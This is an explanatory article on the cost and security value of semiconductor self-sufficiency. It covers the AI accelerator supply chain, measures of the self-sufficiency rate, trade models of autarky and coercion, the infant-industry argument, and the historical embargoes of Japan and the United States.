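# Semiconductor self-sufficiency: its cost, the resilience it buys, and its effect on AI compute governance

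## What chip self-sufficiency would have to replace

Semiconductor self-sufficiency is a country's ability to make the chips it uses without depending on foreign suppliers. China, the United States, Japan and the European Union all subsidise some version of it, and much recent interest concerns AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. The main question is whether making chips at home trades efficiency for resilience. Efficiency means getting the most output of a given quality from given resources in normal times. Resilience means how little supply falls, and how fast it recovers, when a source fails or someone withholds it.

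When chip firms cluster in one region, they share workers, suppliers and ideas, which lowers their costs. Bown and Wang (2024), in *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*, point out that this clustering may have gone too far, because a drought, an epidemic or a blockade in one part of East Asia could now stop production for everybody.

Autarky is the extreme form of self-sufficiency, in which a country meets its needs without foreign trade, in one sector or in all. Few chip policies aim for this. Most aim to raise the self-sufficiency rate, the share of a country's chip use that domestic production meets.

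The answer also matters for compute governance, which means steering or limiting AI development by tracking, allocating or restricting the chips it runs on. Compute governance works through chokepoints, stages of production with so few suppliers that later stages would stop without them. A government with authority over a chokepoint can decide who gets accelerators by using export controls, laws that require a licence to sell listed goods to certain buyers abroad. Marciniak (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that control of such bottlenecks may give states and companies power that does not come directly from military strength. A country that builds its own supply chain protects itself against a cut-off and also moves out of reach of the controls.

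### From design software to server

In 1980 the leading chip companies mostly designed and made their own products, and four of the five largest were American. TSMC, which started in Taiwan in 1987 with $100 million from the government, was the first company to make only chips that other firms had designed. Bown and Wang credit two trade agreements of the 1990s with helping this arrangement spread. One cut tariffs on chips and chipmaking equipment to zero. The other strengthened patents and trade secrets, so designers could hand their plans to a manufacturer with less fear of losing them. Producing an accelerator now involves companies in half a dozen countries.

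Nvidia, an American company, designs the B200, a Blackwell-generation chip that first shipped in late 2024, but owns no factory to make it. Its engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of what the chip should do into a layout of billions of transistors that a factory can print. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, lead the EDA market, followed by Siemens EDA, part of Germany's Siemens. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm, forecast 2025 shares of 32% for Cadence, 30% for Synopsys and 13% for Siemens, or 75% together. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts their combined share above 85%. It counts the simulation-software company Ansys, which Synopsys bought, in Synopsys's share, which may explain some of the gap. It also says that every advanced chip passes through the three firms' software.

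Design alone can involve more than one company. Google designs the architecture of its own accelerator, the TPU, but Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC, according to *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's explanation of how it estimates chip sales.

A chip starts as a wafer, a polished disc of very pure crystalline silicon. The Japanese companies Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are the largest wafer makers, and GlobalWafers of Taiwan, Siltronic of Germany and SK Siltron of South Korea supply most of the rest. Japanese firms also lead in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that goes on the wafer before printing.

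Lithography prints the circuit. A machine projects a pattern in ultraviolet light onto the coated wafer, other machines etch away or deposit material where the light fell, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. Older and coarser layers need only deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and ASML of the Netherlands competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan to supply DUV machines. The finest layers on a leading chip need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes EUV machines. ASML in turn depends on Zeiss in Germany for the mirrors inside them. Chipmakers buy etching, deposition and inspection equipment mainly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

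All this equipment goes into a fab, a plant that makes chips. Bown and Wang put the cost of a new one on the order of $20 billion. A fab's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that function, rises with practice, so money and equipment alone don't determine how well it works. Companies that run fabs for other firms' designs are called foundries, and TSMC is by far the largest. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung of South Korea with 5.9%, SMIC of China with 5.4%, UMC of Taiwan with 3.9% and the American firm GlobalFoundries with 3.2%. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* puts TSMC's share at 73% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 69% at the end of 2024.

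These percentages cover revenue from all chips, including cheap ones that regulate power in laptops, so they probably understate TSMC's share of accelerator manufacturing. Demand for AI chips kept TSMC's lines fully booked at the 5/4nm and 3nm process nodes, which are generations of manufacturing technology (smaller numbers are newer). SMIC's revenue grew by 20% in the same quarter, but TrendForce attributes this to parts for PCs and notebooks, networking products, flash memory and the supporting chips used alongside accelerators in servers.

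A finished processor is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside it and feeds it data fast enough. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) lists only three sellers of HBM: SK hynix with 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung with 33% and the American firm Micron with 18%. A year earlier SK hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Samsung may since have taken the lead. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (Kwon, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, based on Korean export statistics, of $8.7 billion in third-quarter HBM revenue for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. This competition makes buyers less dependent on a single company, but it doesn't reduce their dependence on South Korea, since both firms are South Korean and their combined share rose from 79% to 83% over the year.

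Ordinary memory is a poor guide to HBM. CXMT, a Chinese company, raised its share of all DRAM (the standard working memory of computers) from 4% to 10% in that year, but it does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM ranking. Bown and Wang describe most memory chips as largely interchangeable between suppliers, but each customer has to certify a supplier's HBM before using it. Kwon reports that problems with data signals in SK hynix's HBM4, the newest generation, delayed certification and pushed full production back to the third quarter. A second source of HBM is therefore less useful in an emergency than a second source of ordinary memory.

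Packaging comes next. The B200 has two separate pieces of silicon, which a packaging plant must connect to each other and to the memory stacks with very fine wiring. TSMC does most of this work for leading accelerators, though ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States also offer advanced packaging. A country that makes excellent wafers may still have to send them abroad for packaging.

The last step is assembling the server. Blackwell accelerators usually come in a rack of 72, with 36 ordinary processors, and estimates collected by Epoch AI put the price of a rack between $2.6 million and $3.5 million. Dell and Supermicro of the United States and Foxconn and Quanta of Taiwan all assemble servers, so a buyer who lost one supplier could go to another. Ownership of the finished machines is more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta,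 Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### Four degrees of independence

A government that says it wants "its own chips" could mean quite different things, depending on how much of this chain it hopes to have at home.

The least demanding form of self-sufficiency is own design, in which the country's firms design the accelerator and a foreign foundry makes it. This protects against a foreign designer who refuses to sell or charges too much. Google has this kind of independence as a company, since it can run its models on its own TPUs without buying from Nvidia. But it depends on TSMC to make them, and a government that barred TSMC from filling Google's orders would end TPU production within months.

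A country with its own fab also makes the chip at home, using imported machines and memory. It can keep producing if it loses its foreign foundry, but it is still exposed to embargoes on those imports. An embargo on new lithography machines stops expansion first, because installed machines keep running, and reduces existing output only later, as spare parts and servicing run out. An embargo on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stops production of finished accelerators as soon as the stockpile is gone.

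Making the chipmaking machines and memory domestically as well is much harder, and no country does it for leading accelerators. South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and has an advanced foundry in Samsung, but it buys its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from ASML. The Netherlands has ASML but no leading-edge fab. The United States is strong in design software, etching and deposition equipment and, through Micron, memory, but no US company makes complete EUV machines.

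Having its own materials means that a country also makes the wafers, photoresists, gases and machine parts at home. Only a country with all of this would have autarky in chips. A fab can run for years on machines it already has, but it uses up materials every day and cannot run for years on an old stock of them. Materials are easy to overlook because they make up a small part of an accelerator's price.

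A country need not acquire these in order, as the Dutch case shows, and it may be further along for some products than for others. Bown and Wang contrast the latest AI processor with the chip that controls a car window, which may differ little from one made ten years ago. A country could make the window chip entirely with its own equipment while depending on other countries for every step after design in producing the AI processor.

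The market shares above classify production by the nationality of the company. Micron counts as American although it makes much of its memory in Asia, and a TSMC plant in Arizona adds to Taiwan's share. Reshoring means moving production to the home country, whether or not the inputs come from there. It raises domestic output but may leave the country just as dependent on foreign owners, machines and memory. Location matters more if the fear is an earthquake or a blockade, but ownership also matters if the fear is that a foreign government will give orders to its own companies.

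### How the self-sufficiency rate depends on the measure

Even for a single product such as accelerators, the self-sufficiency rate can come out high or low for the same country in the same year. To calculate it, one multiplies the number of chips of each type by some weight, adds up the total for home-made chips, and divides by the total for all the chips the country installs:

$S = \frac{\sum_{home} n_i w_i}{\sum_{all} n_i w_i}$

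where $n_i$ is the number of chips of type $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight. A weight of 1 gives the share by number, and the price gives the share by value. For computing power the usual weight is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines as the chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100e.

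Suppose a country installs a million accelerators in a year. It makes 600,000 of them itself, each worth 0.3 H100e and priced at $10,000. It imports the other 400,000, each as fast as a TPUv7 and priced at $35,000. (The country and its prices are invented.)

| | Number | Value | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-made | 600,000 | $6 billion | 180,000 H100e |
| Imported | 400,000 | $14 billion | 920,000 H100e |
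| Self-sufficiency rate | 60% | 30% | 16% |

A country could make most of its own AI chips and still get five-sixths of its new computing power from abroad. These figures would be the same even if its fabs relied on imported lithography machines and its chips contained imported HBM. In that case, the share of its AI chips that it could keep making for years with no foreign supplier at any stage would be zero.

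For AI, the share by computing power is usually the most informative of the three, but it relies on rated specifications, and a chip with slow memory or poor software will fall short of its rated speed. The sales figures behind it are also rough. Epoch AI's ranges mostly extend about a factor of 1.5 either side of the central estimate. If the home output in the example were that uncertain, the 16% could be anything from 12% to 23%.

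Measuring self-sufficiency by value is misleading for a different reason, because most of the price of a leading accelerator is the designer's profit. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, and a gross margin of 75% to 80% would put its price at $25,000 to $32,000. A country that carried out every physical step of making the B200 for Nvidia would account for a quarter of its value or less, and a country that only designed it would account for the rest.

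Published figures often measure market share by the number of chips sold. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* cites estimates from the research firm IDC that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI accelerators sold in China in 2025, or 41%. This figure counts chips by seller and does not show who made the memory or the machines used to make the chips. It also does not establish the Chinese companies' share of computing power, which could be lower or higher than 41%. Some of the chips Nvidia sold in China that year were H20s, which it had heavily downgraded for that market.

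These rates all describe a year's purchases, but a country's AI developers use all the chips it has installed so far. An accelerator lasts perhaps three to six years, so a country that lost all its imports tomorrow would keep nearly all its computing power at first. An embargo on food or fuel would take effect much sooner. But if the country stopped adding chips, its share of the world's stock would soon be much smaller, because sales have grown so fast that chips from the last two years make up most of that stock.

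## What economic theory says about giving up trade for security

How much a country loses when chip imports stop depends on how well home products can replace the foreign ones. A self-sufficiency rate doesn't measure this, so a country with a low rate can lose less than one with a high rate. Ossa and Redding (2026), in *The Economics of Tariffs*, compare trade to an improvement in production technology. A country that sells wheat and buys machines has, in effect, a way of turning wheat into machines, which it gives up under autarky.

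### The cost of autarky in the simplest model

Economists often estimate this loss with the Armington model, in which every country makes its own kind of good and buyers want some of each. Suppose that an hour of work makes one unit of the home good, so that its price $p_H$ equals the hourly wage $w$, and that the imported good costs $p_M$. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily home goods replace imports. If imports become 1% dearer relative to home goods, buyers cut their ratio of imports to home goods by about $\sigma$ percent. Under the standard assumption that $\sigma$ is constant and above 1, the cheapest basket that gives buyers one unit of satisfaction costs

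$P = (p_H^{1-\sigma} + p_M^{1-\sigma})^{1/(1-\sigma)}$

and the share of spending that goes to home goods is

$\lambda = (p_H / P)^{1-\sigma}$

Real income is the number of baskets that an hour's wage buys, $w/P$. Since the wage equals the home price, this is the same as $p_H/P$, and rearranging the equation for $\lambda$ turns it into $\lambda^{-1/(\sigma-1)}$. Under autarky people spend everything on home goods, so $\lambda$ is 1 and real income is 1 as well. Dividing real income under autarky by real income under trade gives $\lambda^{1/(\sigma-1)}$, and so

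$\text{loss from autarky} = 1 - \lambda^{1/(\sigma-1)}$

The formula doesn't require import prices, because the spending share already reflects them. In *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012) prove that it also holds in much more elaborate models, including some in which firms differ in productivity and decide whether to export. Their proof requires balanced trade, profits that stay a constant share of revenue, and import demand with a constant elasticity. For the United States in 2000, when imports made up 7% of spending, they calculate that giving up trade would have lowered real income by only 0.7% to 1.4%.

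The values $\lambda = 0.87$ and $\sigma = 3.64$ roughly fit the United States just before its trade embargo of 1807. *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin, 2005) puts exports at about 13% of national output at the time, and 3.64 is the median estimate of $\sigma$ in *Estimating the welfare costs of autarky* (Esposito, 2020). With these values, the exponent is 1/2.64, or 0.379, and 0.87 to that power is 0.949, so autarky would cost about 5% of real income. The loss is smaller than the 13% of spending that went abroad because people switch to domestic goods that are nearly as good.

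If home goods are poor replacements, the loss grows quickly, even with the import share fixed at 13%:

| σ | Loss of real income from autarky |
|---|---|
| 11 | 1.4% |
| 6 | 2.7% |
| 3.64 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 1.5 | 24% |
| 1.2 | 50% |

As $\sigma$ falls towards 1, the loss approaches 100%. At that point the economy can't function without the import, no matter how little it spends on it.

An average $\sigma$ for a whole economy can hide inputs like this. Before the embargo, according to Irwin, nearly half of American imports were goods such as sugar, coffee, tea and wine, which East Coast producers could not easily start making. They could expand their output of cotton goods, glass and iron much more readily. *Why Trade Matters After All* (Ossa, 2012) finds that estimated gains from trade rise greatly when $\sigma$ can differ between industries, because a few imports are critical to everything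 else.

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. If each industry takes a fixed share of spending, losing the imports of an industry with share $\beta$ multiplies real income by $\lambda^{\beta/(\sigma-1)}$, where $\lambda$ and $\sigma$ are now measured for that industry alone. Suppose a country spends 2% of its income on chips and imports 90% of them. Losing those imports would lower real income by 0.9% if $\sigma = 6$ and by 8.8% if $\sigma = 1.5$. The larger loss is more than four times what the country had spent on chips.

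The right value of $\sigma$ for chips depends on how long buyers have to adjust. Within a week, buyers can't replace a missing stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but over ten years a domestic firm might learn to make it. The basic formula also leaves out goods used as inputs to other goods, as nearly all chips are. Esposito notes that this omission may lead the model to understate the gains from trade.

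### When home capacity pays as insurance

The loss from autarky is both the damage a country suffers if someone cuts it off and the cost it bears if it cuts itself off to be safe. Suppose σ is 3.64 for a country that has had years to adjust and 1.5 for one whose imports stop without warning. With the same 13% import share, permanent autarky costs 5% of income every year, and a surprise cut-off costs 24% in the year it happens. A country that chose autarky purely to avoid the surprise would come out ahead only if cut-offs happened in more than one year in five. Few countries face a risk that high, so the security argument is much stronger for a handful of inputs than for trade in general.

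For a single input, home capacity works like an insurance policy. The premium is the extra cost of making the input at home in normal years, and the payout is the damage that the country avoids in a bad one. If people care only about average outcomes, the capacity pays when

$C < p \times (L_0 - L_1)$

where $C$ is the extra cost per year, $p$ is the chance of a disruption in any year, $L_0$ is the loss from a disruption without the home capacity and $L_1$ is the loss with it.

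Suppose a home fab costs $2 billion a year more than buying the same chips abroad, and would reduce the damage from a cut-off from $60 billion to $10 billion. It would avoid $50 billion of damage, so it's worth having if the chance of a cut-off is above 4% a year. But suppose the fab needs imported HBM to turn its wafers into finished accelerators, and the same event stops the HBM. The fab might then avoid only $5 billion of damage, and the chance of a cut-off would have to be above 40% a year to justify it. Many arguments for reshoring mistakenly count the whole loss from a disruption, as if a new fab would prevent all of it.

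The condition is too strict in one way, because people dislike large losses and willingly pay more for fire insurance than they lose to fire on average. A government could reasonably do the same. The condition is also too lenient, because it compares the home fab only with doing nothing. If a stockpile that costs $500 million a year would avoid most of the same damage, only the additional damage the fab would avoid can justify its cost.

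Home capacity may lower the chance of disruption, $p$, as well as the loss, because a foreign government has less reason to impose an embargo on a country that can withstand one. Grossman, Helpman and Lhuillier (2023), in *Supply Chain Resilience*, trace a related idea to a 1976 model by Bhagwati and Srinivasan, in which the likelihood of a trade restriction depends on how much a country trades. Home capacity that deters embargoes could be worth its cost even if nobody ever needs its output.

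### Two foreign sources or one at home

Two foreign suppliers can be safer than one home supplier, even if each is riskier on its own. Suppose a home fab has a 3% chance of failing in a given year, through fire, flood, strike or technical trouble, and each of two foreign fabs has a 10% chance. If the foreign fabs fail independently, the chance of losing both is 10% of 10%, or 1%. A buyer who used both would lose all supply a third as often as a buyer who relied on the home fab alone.

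This advantage depends heavily on the fabs failing independently. Suppose 5 of each foreign fab's 10 percentage points of risk come from a single event, such as a regional war, that would stop both. Each fab is as reliable as before, but the chance of losing both is now about 5.3%. In general, if each source fails with probability $p$ and the correlation between their failures is $r$, the chance of losing both is $p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$.

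| Arrangement | Yearly chance of losing all supply |
|---|---|
| One home fab | 3% |
| Two foreign fabs, independent | 1% |
| Two foreign fabs, half of each one's risk shared | 5.3% |
| One home and one foreign fab, independent | 0.3% |

With these numbers, the home fab becomes the safer choice once the correlation exceeds about 0.22. Combining a home fab with a foreign one is safer than either option, as long as no single event can stop both fabs.

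Many events could disrupt several chip suppliers at once. SK hynix and Samsung are separate companies, but a war in Korea would threaten the HBM supply from both. Foundries in different countries all get their extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from ASML, and a home fab that uses those machines shares the risk. A backup supplier also needs spare capacity. When TSMC's advanced lines are fully booked, a buyer who has just lost another foundry can't move much production there.

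### Whether private firms insure enough

Firms have their own incentive to avoid running out of inputs. Grossman and colleagues cite interviews in which McKinsey, the consulting firm, found that companies faced a disruption lasting one to two months every 3.7 years on average. Over a decade, companies could expect disruptions to wipe out 42% of a year's pretax earnings. A government has a case for subsidising backups only if this private incentive is weaker than the public one, and Grossman and colleagues built a model to find out when it is.

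Each firm in the model turns one custom-made input into a distinct consumer product. It can pay a fixed cost to set up a supplier at home, where inputs are more expensive, or abroad, where disruptions are more likely. It can also pay for both. A single supplier can fail, or a shock can close every supplier in a country. The firms that can still get inputs then set their prices and sell to customers left without an alternative.

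A firm's incentives can lead it to insure against shortages more or less than would be best for everyone. Having the product during a shortage is worth more to customers than they pay for it, and the firm ignores this extra benefit, which encourages it to insure too little. But a firm with a backup also takes customers from rivals that have run out. An accelerator designer with a second foundry, for example, could sell at high prices while its competitors waited for chips. The firm counts all of the resulting profit as a gain, although part of it is just a transfer from its rivals, and this encourages it to insure too much.

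The net result depends on how customers respond to price. If they are equally sensitive at every price, the two effects cancel out. Firms still insure too little against disruptions, because they charge more than their costs and people therefore buy too little of their products. Subsidising consumption would fix this, but governments rarely can, since the right subsidy may change with each disruption. The next best policy is to subsidise firms that have two suppliers, with no extra subsidy for choosing a domestic one.

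If customers become more sensitive to price as prices rise, which Grossman and colleagues consider typical of many consumer goods, the profit from rivals' misfortune outweighs the benefit that firms ignore. The best policy may then be to tax backups. A subsidy can still be best if demand for the whole product group responds strongly to price, because high markups then do more harm.

In this second case the government generally needs another policy to influence where firms buy, and that policy may favour foreign suppliers. In simulations where costs are equal and the foreign country is riskier, the best policy shifts purchases abroad, because many firms choose home suppliers and a disaster at home would leave few products on sale. When foreign suppliers are cheaper and equally safe, many firms buy abroad, and the best policy shifts purchases towards home suppliers.

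These results weaken the argument that supply risk alone justifies subsidies for reshoring. They do less damage to the case for chip subsidies. The model includes only the losses of one industry and its customers, while a chip shortage can stop car factories and weapons programmes whose losses the chip buyer doesn't consider. It also has only one foreign country, so "diversification" means one supplier at home and one abroad, and the model can't be used to compare two foreign sources with a home one. Finally, it treats the risks as fixed, which leaves out deliberate decisions to cut off supply.

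### Coercion and the value of an alternative

A backup supply can make coercion less likely, whereas it has no effect on the chance of an earthquake. A government that wants something from another country will look for an input that country can't replace. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model a powerful country, the hegemon, that threatens to withhold its products unless foreign firms do as it asks. A foreign firm can comply and keep buying, or refuse and manage without. The hegemon's power over the firm is the difference between the firm's profits in these two situations, since the firm will accept any demand that costs it less than that.

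Scale economies widen the gap. Clayton and colleagues use payment systems as their main example. A payment system becomes more useful as more banks join, so a single global system is efficient, but its alternatives stay small and inferior. They argue that the logic applies to other industries with scale economies, and it fits foundries well. A foundry that makes most of the world's advanced chips can spread its development costs over more wafers and gets more practice, so its customers benefit from cheaper chips. Its rivals get fewer orders and less practice, so customers who lose access to the leader have no good alternative, which gives power to the government that controls the leading firm.

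This power rises very steeply as control becomes complete. If the hegemon controls a share $\omega$ of a country's imports of some input, withholding it multiplies the price of the imported bundle by

$\left(\frac{1}{1-\omega}\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}$

where $\sigma$ is now the elasticity of substitution between different foreign suppliers. It is the autarky formula in another form, with the share of supply that remains, $1-\omega$, in the place of $\lambda$.

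| Share the hegemon controls | Price multiple if σ = 2 | Price multiple if σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 2.5 |

With σ at 2, reducing the hegemon's share from 90% to 80% halves the price its victim would face, from ten times the normal level to five. Reducing the share from 50% to 40% lowers the price only from twice the normal level to about 1.7 times. How much the country suffers also depends on how much it spends on the input and how well home products can replace it. Clayton and colleagues conclude that countries could get much of the security they want by diversifying a few chokepoints and leaving the rest of their trade alone.

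This calculation should be applied to chips with caution, because it assumes that the target is small enough to buy more from the remaining suppliers without raising their prices. A second foundry with 10% of the market could supply a small country, but not China or the United States. The hegemon's share should also include the share of every country that would join its threat, since switching from an American toolmaker to a Japanese one doesn't help a buyer if both governments impose the same embargo. Clayton and colleagues calculate power both for the United States alone and for an American coalition that includes Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which covers most of the accelerator supply chain outside China.

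The formula also breaks down when the hegemon controls the entire supply of an input, as it does with EUV machines, because the price becomes infinite. Clayton and colleagues assume that this case doesn't arise. A small alternative supplier of EUV machines would be extremely valuable, but the scale economies that keep competitors out would also make its machines expensive and poor, at least at first. Diversification is therefore likely to be hardest for the inputs where it would help most.

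Self-protection can also go too far when every country does it. In the basic version of the model, governments first decide how much to restrict the hegemon's service and how much to subsidise their own. The hegemon then makes demands that leave each country no better off than if it had refused. A country therefore gains nothing from using the better foreign service, and using it takes business from the home alternative, which leaves the country worse off if it refuses. Every government responds by banning the foreign service and subsidising its own.

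Each country that leaves the shared system makes it less useful to those that remain, which gives them more reason to leave. No government takes this into account, because the harm falls on foreigners. All of them end up worse off than in a world with no threats and no defences against threats. Even the hegemon loses, because it has no leverage over a country that buys nothing from it. Clayton and colleagues regard complete fragmentation as an extreme result of their simplest assumptions, but countries still tend towards fragmentation in their general model.

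A hegemon can avoid fragmentation by credibly promising to take only a small part of the benefit that other countries get from its service. They then keep using the service, and both sides do better than they would under fragmentation. Rules and international organisations can make such a promise believable. Without one, frequent threats lead other countries to build alternatives, so a hegemon that wants to stay powerful should keep its prices low and rarely use coercion.

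### The infant-industry argument

In the arguments so far, home production is a cost that a country accepts for safety. Friedrich List, a German economist, thought protection could also make a country richer. In *The National System of Political Economy* (1841), he argued that British manufacturers undersold German ones largely because they had started earlier and had accumulated skills, capital and suppliers. Free trade, he thought, would preserve that lead. He cared more about a nation's capacity to produce than about the cheap goods it could buy today. He wanted countries capable of catching up to put temporary tariffs on manufactures, then adopt free trade once they had caught up.

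The modern form of the argument rests on learning by doing. Suppose that unit cost falls with cumulative output $Q$ according to

$c(Q) = c_1 Q^{-b}$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling of output then cuts cost by a fraction $1 - 2^{-b}$, which is the learning rate. If the learning rate is 20% (a round number for illustration), a newcomer with a tenth of the leader's cumulative output has unit costs about 2.1 times as high. Buyers choose the leader, who gets the orders and learns even more.

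Now suppose the newcomer would be 20% cheaper than the leader if the two had equal experience. It still starts with costs about 1.7 times the leader's, so it gets no orders and never gains the experience that would make it cheaper. The producer that started first keeps the market, and everyone pays more for chips than they need to. A subsidy that gave the newcomer enough experience would pay for itself and could then stop.

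For chips, security makes this argument stronger. A fab's yield improves with practice, and a government can't make up ten years of practice once an embargo begins. Producing at a loss in peacetime builds the skill before imports stop. Grossman and colleagues mention a 1979 model by Arad and Hillman that combines learning by doing with the threat of an embargo. A latecomer in this industry can catch up, as TSMC did after starting with government money in 1987 and going on to lead the world.

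But the argument holds only under certain conditions. John Stuart Mill said that the industry must eventually survive without help. Charles Bastable, an Irish economist, added that the later gains must be large enough to repay the cost of the support, with interest. Suppose that support costs $3 billion a year until the industry matures, that the country then gains $2 billion a year forever, and that the interest rate is 5%. If the industry matures in eight years, the present value of the support is $19 billion and that of the gains is $27 billion. If it takes fifteen years, the support costs $31 billion and the gains are worth $19 billion. The break-even point is between ten and eleven years, so a three-year delay would be enough to make the eight-year programme a bad investment.

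A subsidy also makes sense only if private investors have a reason not to fund the firm themselves. In many industries, investors fund firms through years of losses while they learn, because they expect profits later. They may not do so if they can't or won't wait that long, or if much of the benefit goes to others, as when trained engineers move to rival firms or local suppliers improve. To catch up, the newcomer must also improve faster than the leader, either because it learns faster or because the leader slows down. And the government must be able to withdraw support from a firm that isn't catching up, which is politically difficult once the firm employs thousands of people and the government has called it vital to national security.

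A fab that never catches up fails Mill's test but might still satisfy the insurance condition. Its supporters would then have to defend the extra cost as a permanent annual premium and drop the claim that the fab will eventually pay for itself.

Self-sufficiency can also slow the learning that is supposed to justify it. TSMC gained its experience by making chips for designers around the world, while a fab that serves only its home market has fewer wafers to learn from. If four countries each took a quarter of world production and learned nothing from one another, each would have a quarter of the experience that a single producer would have. With a 20% learning rate, their unit costs would be 56% higher than the single producer's.

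## Measured costs of cutting off trade

Economists can rarely test the autarky-loss formula, because market economies almost never stop trading altogether. They have whole-economy estimates from three exceptions: Japan before it opened in 1859, the United States during its embargo of 1807 to 1809, and the Gaza Strip under blockade from 2007 to 2010. A fourth episode, Napoleon's blockade of British goods, shows how protection can help a single industry.

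| Episode | Imports when trade was open | Estimated cost of not trading | Time without trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | about 4% of GDP | at most 8–9% of GDP | over 200 years |
| United States | about 13% of national output | about 5% of national output | 14 months |
| Gaza | about 30% of spending, leaving out energy | 14–27% of household spending | about 3 years |

None of the three stopped trade completely, and their costs were not proportional to the imports they lost. Japan imported the least, but its cost may have been the highest relative to its imports.

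### Japan's opening in 1859

From 1639 Japan's rulers forbade their subjects to travel abroad and admitted only a few Dutch and Chinese ships a year. An American naval squadron arrived in 1853, and Japan was too weak to resist the Western powers' demands. It opened its ports in July 1859 under treaties that kept tariffs very low. Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, ask how much richer Japan would have been in 1851–53 if it had already been trading.

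One estimate of Japan's gain from trade values its actual imports and exports from 1868 to 1875, scaled down for economic growth, at the Japanese prices of 1851–53. Japan exported silk and tea, which had been cheap at home, and imported goods such as cotton cloth, which had been expensive. At the old prices, the imports were worth more than the exports that paid for them. The difference measures the gain from trade.

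This measure is an upper bound because it leaves out the cost of changing what the country produces. Suppose Japan exports silk worth 10 ryō (a gold coin) at the old prices and receives cloth worth 15. The gain appears to be 5. But if workers had to leave cloth-making to produce the extra silk, and cloth output fell by 11, people have as much silk as before and only 4 ryō more cloth. In general,

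$\text{gain} = p \cdot m - p \cdot (x_A - x_T)$

where $p$ is the list of old prices, $m$ is net imports of each good, and $x_A$ and $x_T$ are the country's output without and with trade. The last term can't be negative, because producers in competitive markets had already chosen the most valuable mix of output at the old prices. Bernhofen and Brown can calculate only the first term. They think the second was small, since Japan more than doubled its silk output within ten years without steeply rising costs.

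The first term comes to 0.22 ryō per person. Income per person is much less certain, because no national accounts exist for the period. One estimate is based on village reports from a single domain with a sixtieth of Japan's population, and another is extrapolated back from national figures for 1878–82. These estimates give an upper bound between 5.4% and 9.1% of GDP. Bernhofen and Brown settle on 8 to 9%, but in a later summary of their work they give about 7%.

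Woollens and muskets made up about a fifth of imports but about two-thirds of the calculated gain. Japan had no sheep, and its weapons had barely improved in 200 years. To value woollens without trade, Bernhofen and Brown used the prices of the few that Dutch and Chinese traders had brought in around 1830, which were two and a half to five times the prices in China. Much of the total therefore depends on a few old prices, but the pattern supports Ossa's argument about critical imports. The basic formula, with imports at 4% of spending and the American elasticity of 3.64, would give a loss of only 1.5%.

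The estimate also leaves out the gains from foreign technology. Bernhofen and Brown chose years when Japan had imported almost no Western machinery, to isolate the gain from exchanging goods. They expect the longer-run gains to be much larger. J. Richard Huber's 1971 estimate put the increase in real income at up to 65%, but it covered years when Western technology was arriving and relied on urban wages, which don't represent the whole economy.

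### The American embargo of 1807 to 1809

In December 1807, Congress banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports. President Thomas Jefferson wanted to protect the ships from seizure during the Napoleonic Wars and pressure Britain. Exports of American goods fell from $49 million to $9 million in a year. Imports fell by only about half, partly because ships already abroad could still bring goods home. In the United States, prices of export goods such as cotton and flour fell by about 27%, and prices of imported goods rose by about a third.

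Irwin uses these price changes much as Bernhofen and Brown use Japan's. At embargo prices, the imports of 1807 were worth $47 million more than the exports and shipping services that had paid for them. He subtracts about $9 million for tariff revenue and the trade imbalance, since some imports still arrived, and another $5 million because producers and consumers could switch to other goods. The remaining $33 million was 4.9% of national output.

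The allowance for switching is largely a guess. Irwin has no data on consumption, so he assumes that consumers saved as much by switching as producers did. The cost would be 5.5% with no switching and 4.2% with much more. This range doesn't reflect possible errors in the prices or in national output, so the true uncertainty is greater. Irwin put the cost at 8% in a 2001 working paper, but revised it to about 5% in the published version.

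Esposito instead uses 16 years of pre-embargo data to estimate how readily Americans switched between home and foreign goods. Because demand also affects prices, the estimate relies on price differences caused by tariffs. The resulting elasticity is 3.64. Applying the autarky-loss formula to the rise in the share of spending on home goods, from 83% to 91%, then gives a loss of 3.6% of real income, or 4.3% after adjusting for tariff revenue and the trade imbalance. Allowing for statistical error in the elasticity gives a range of 2.83–8.14%.

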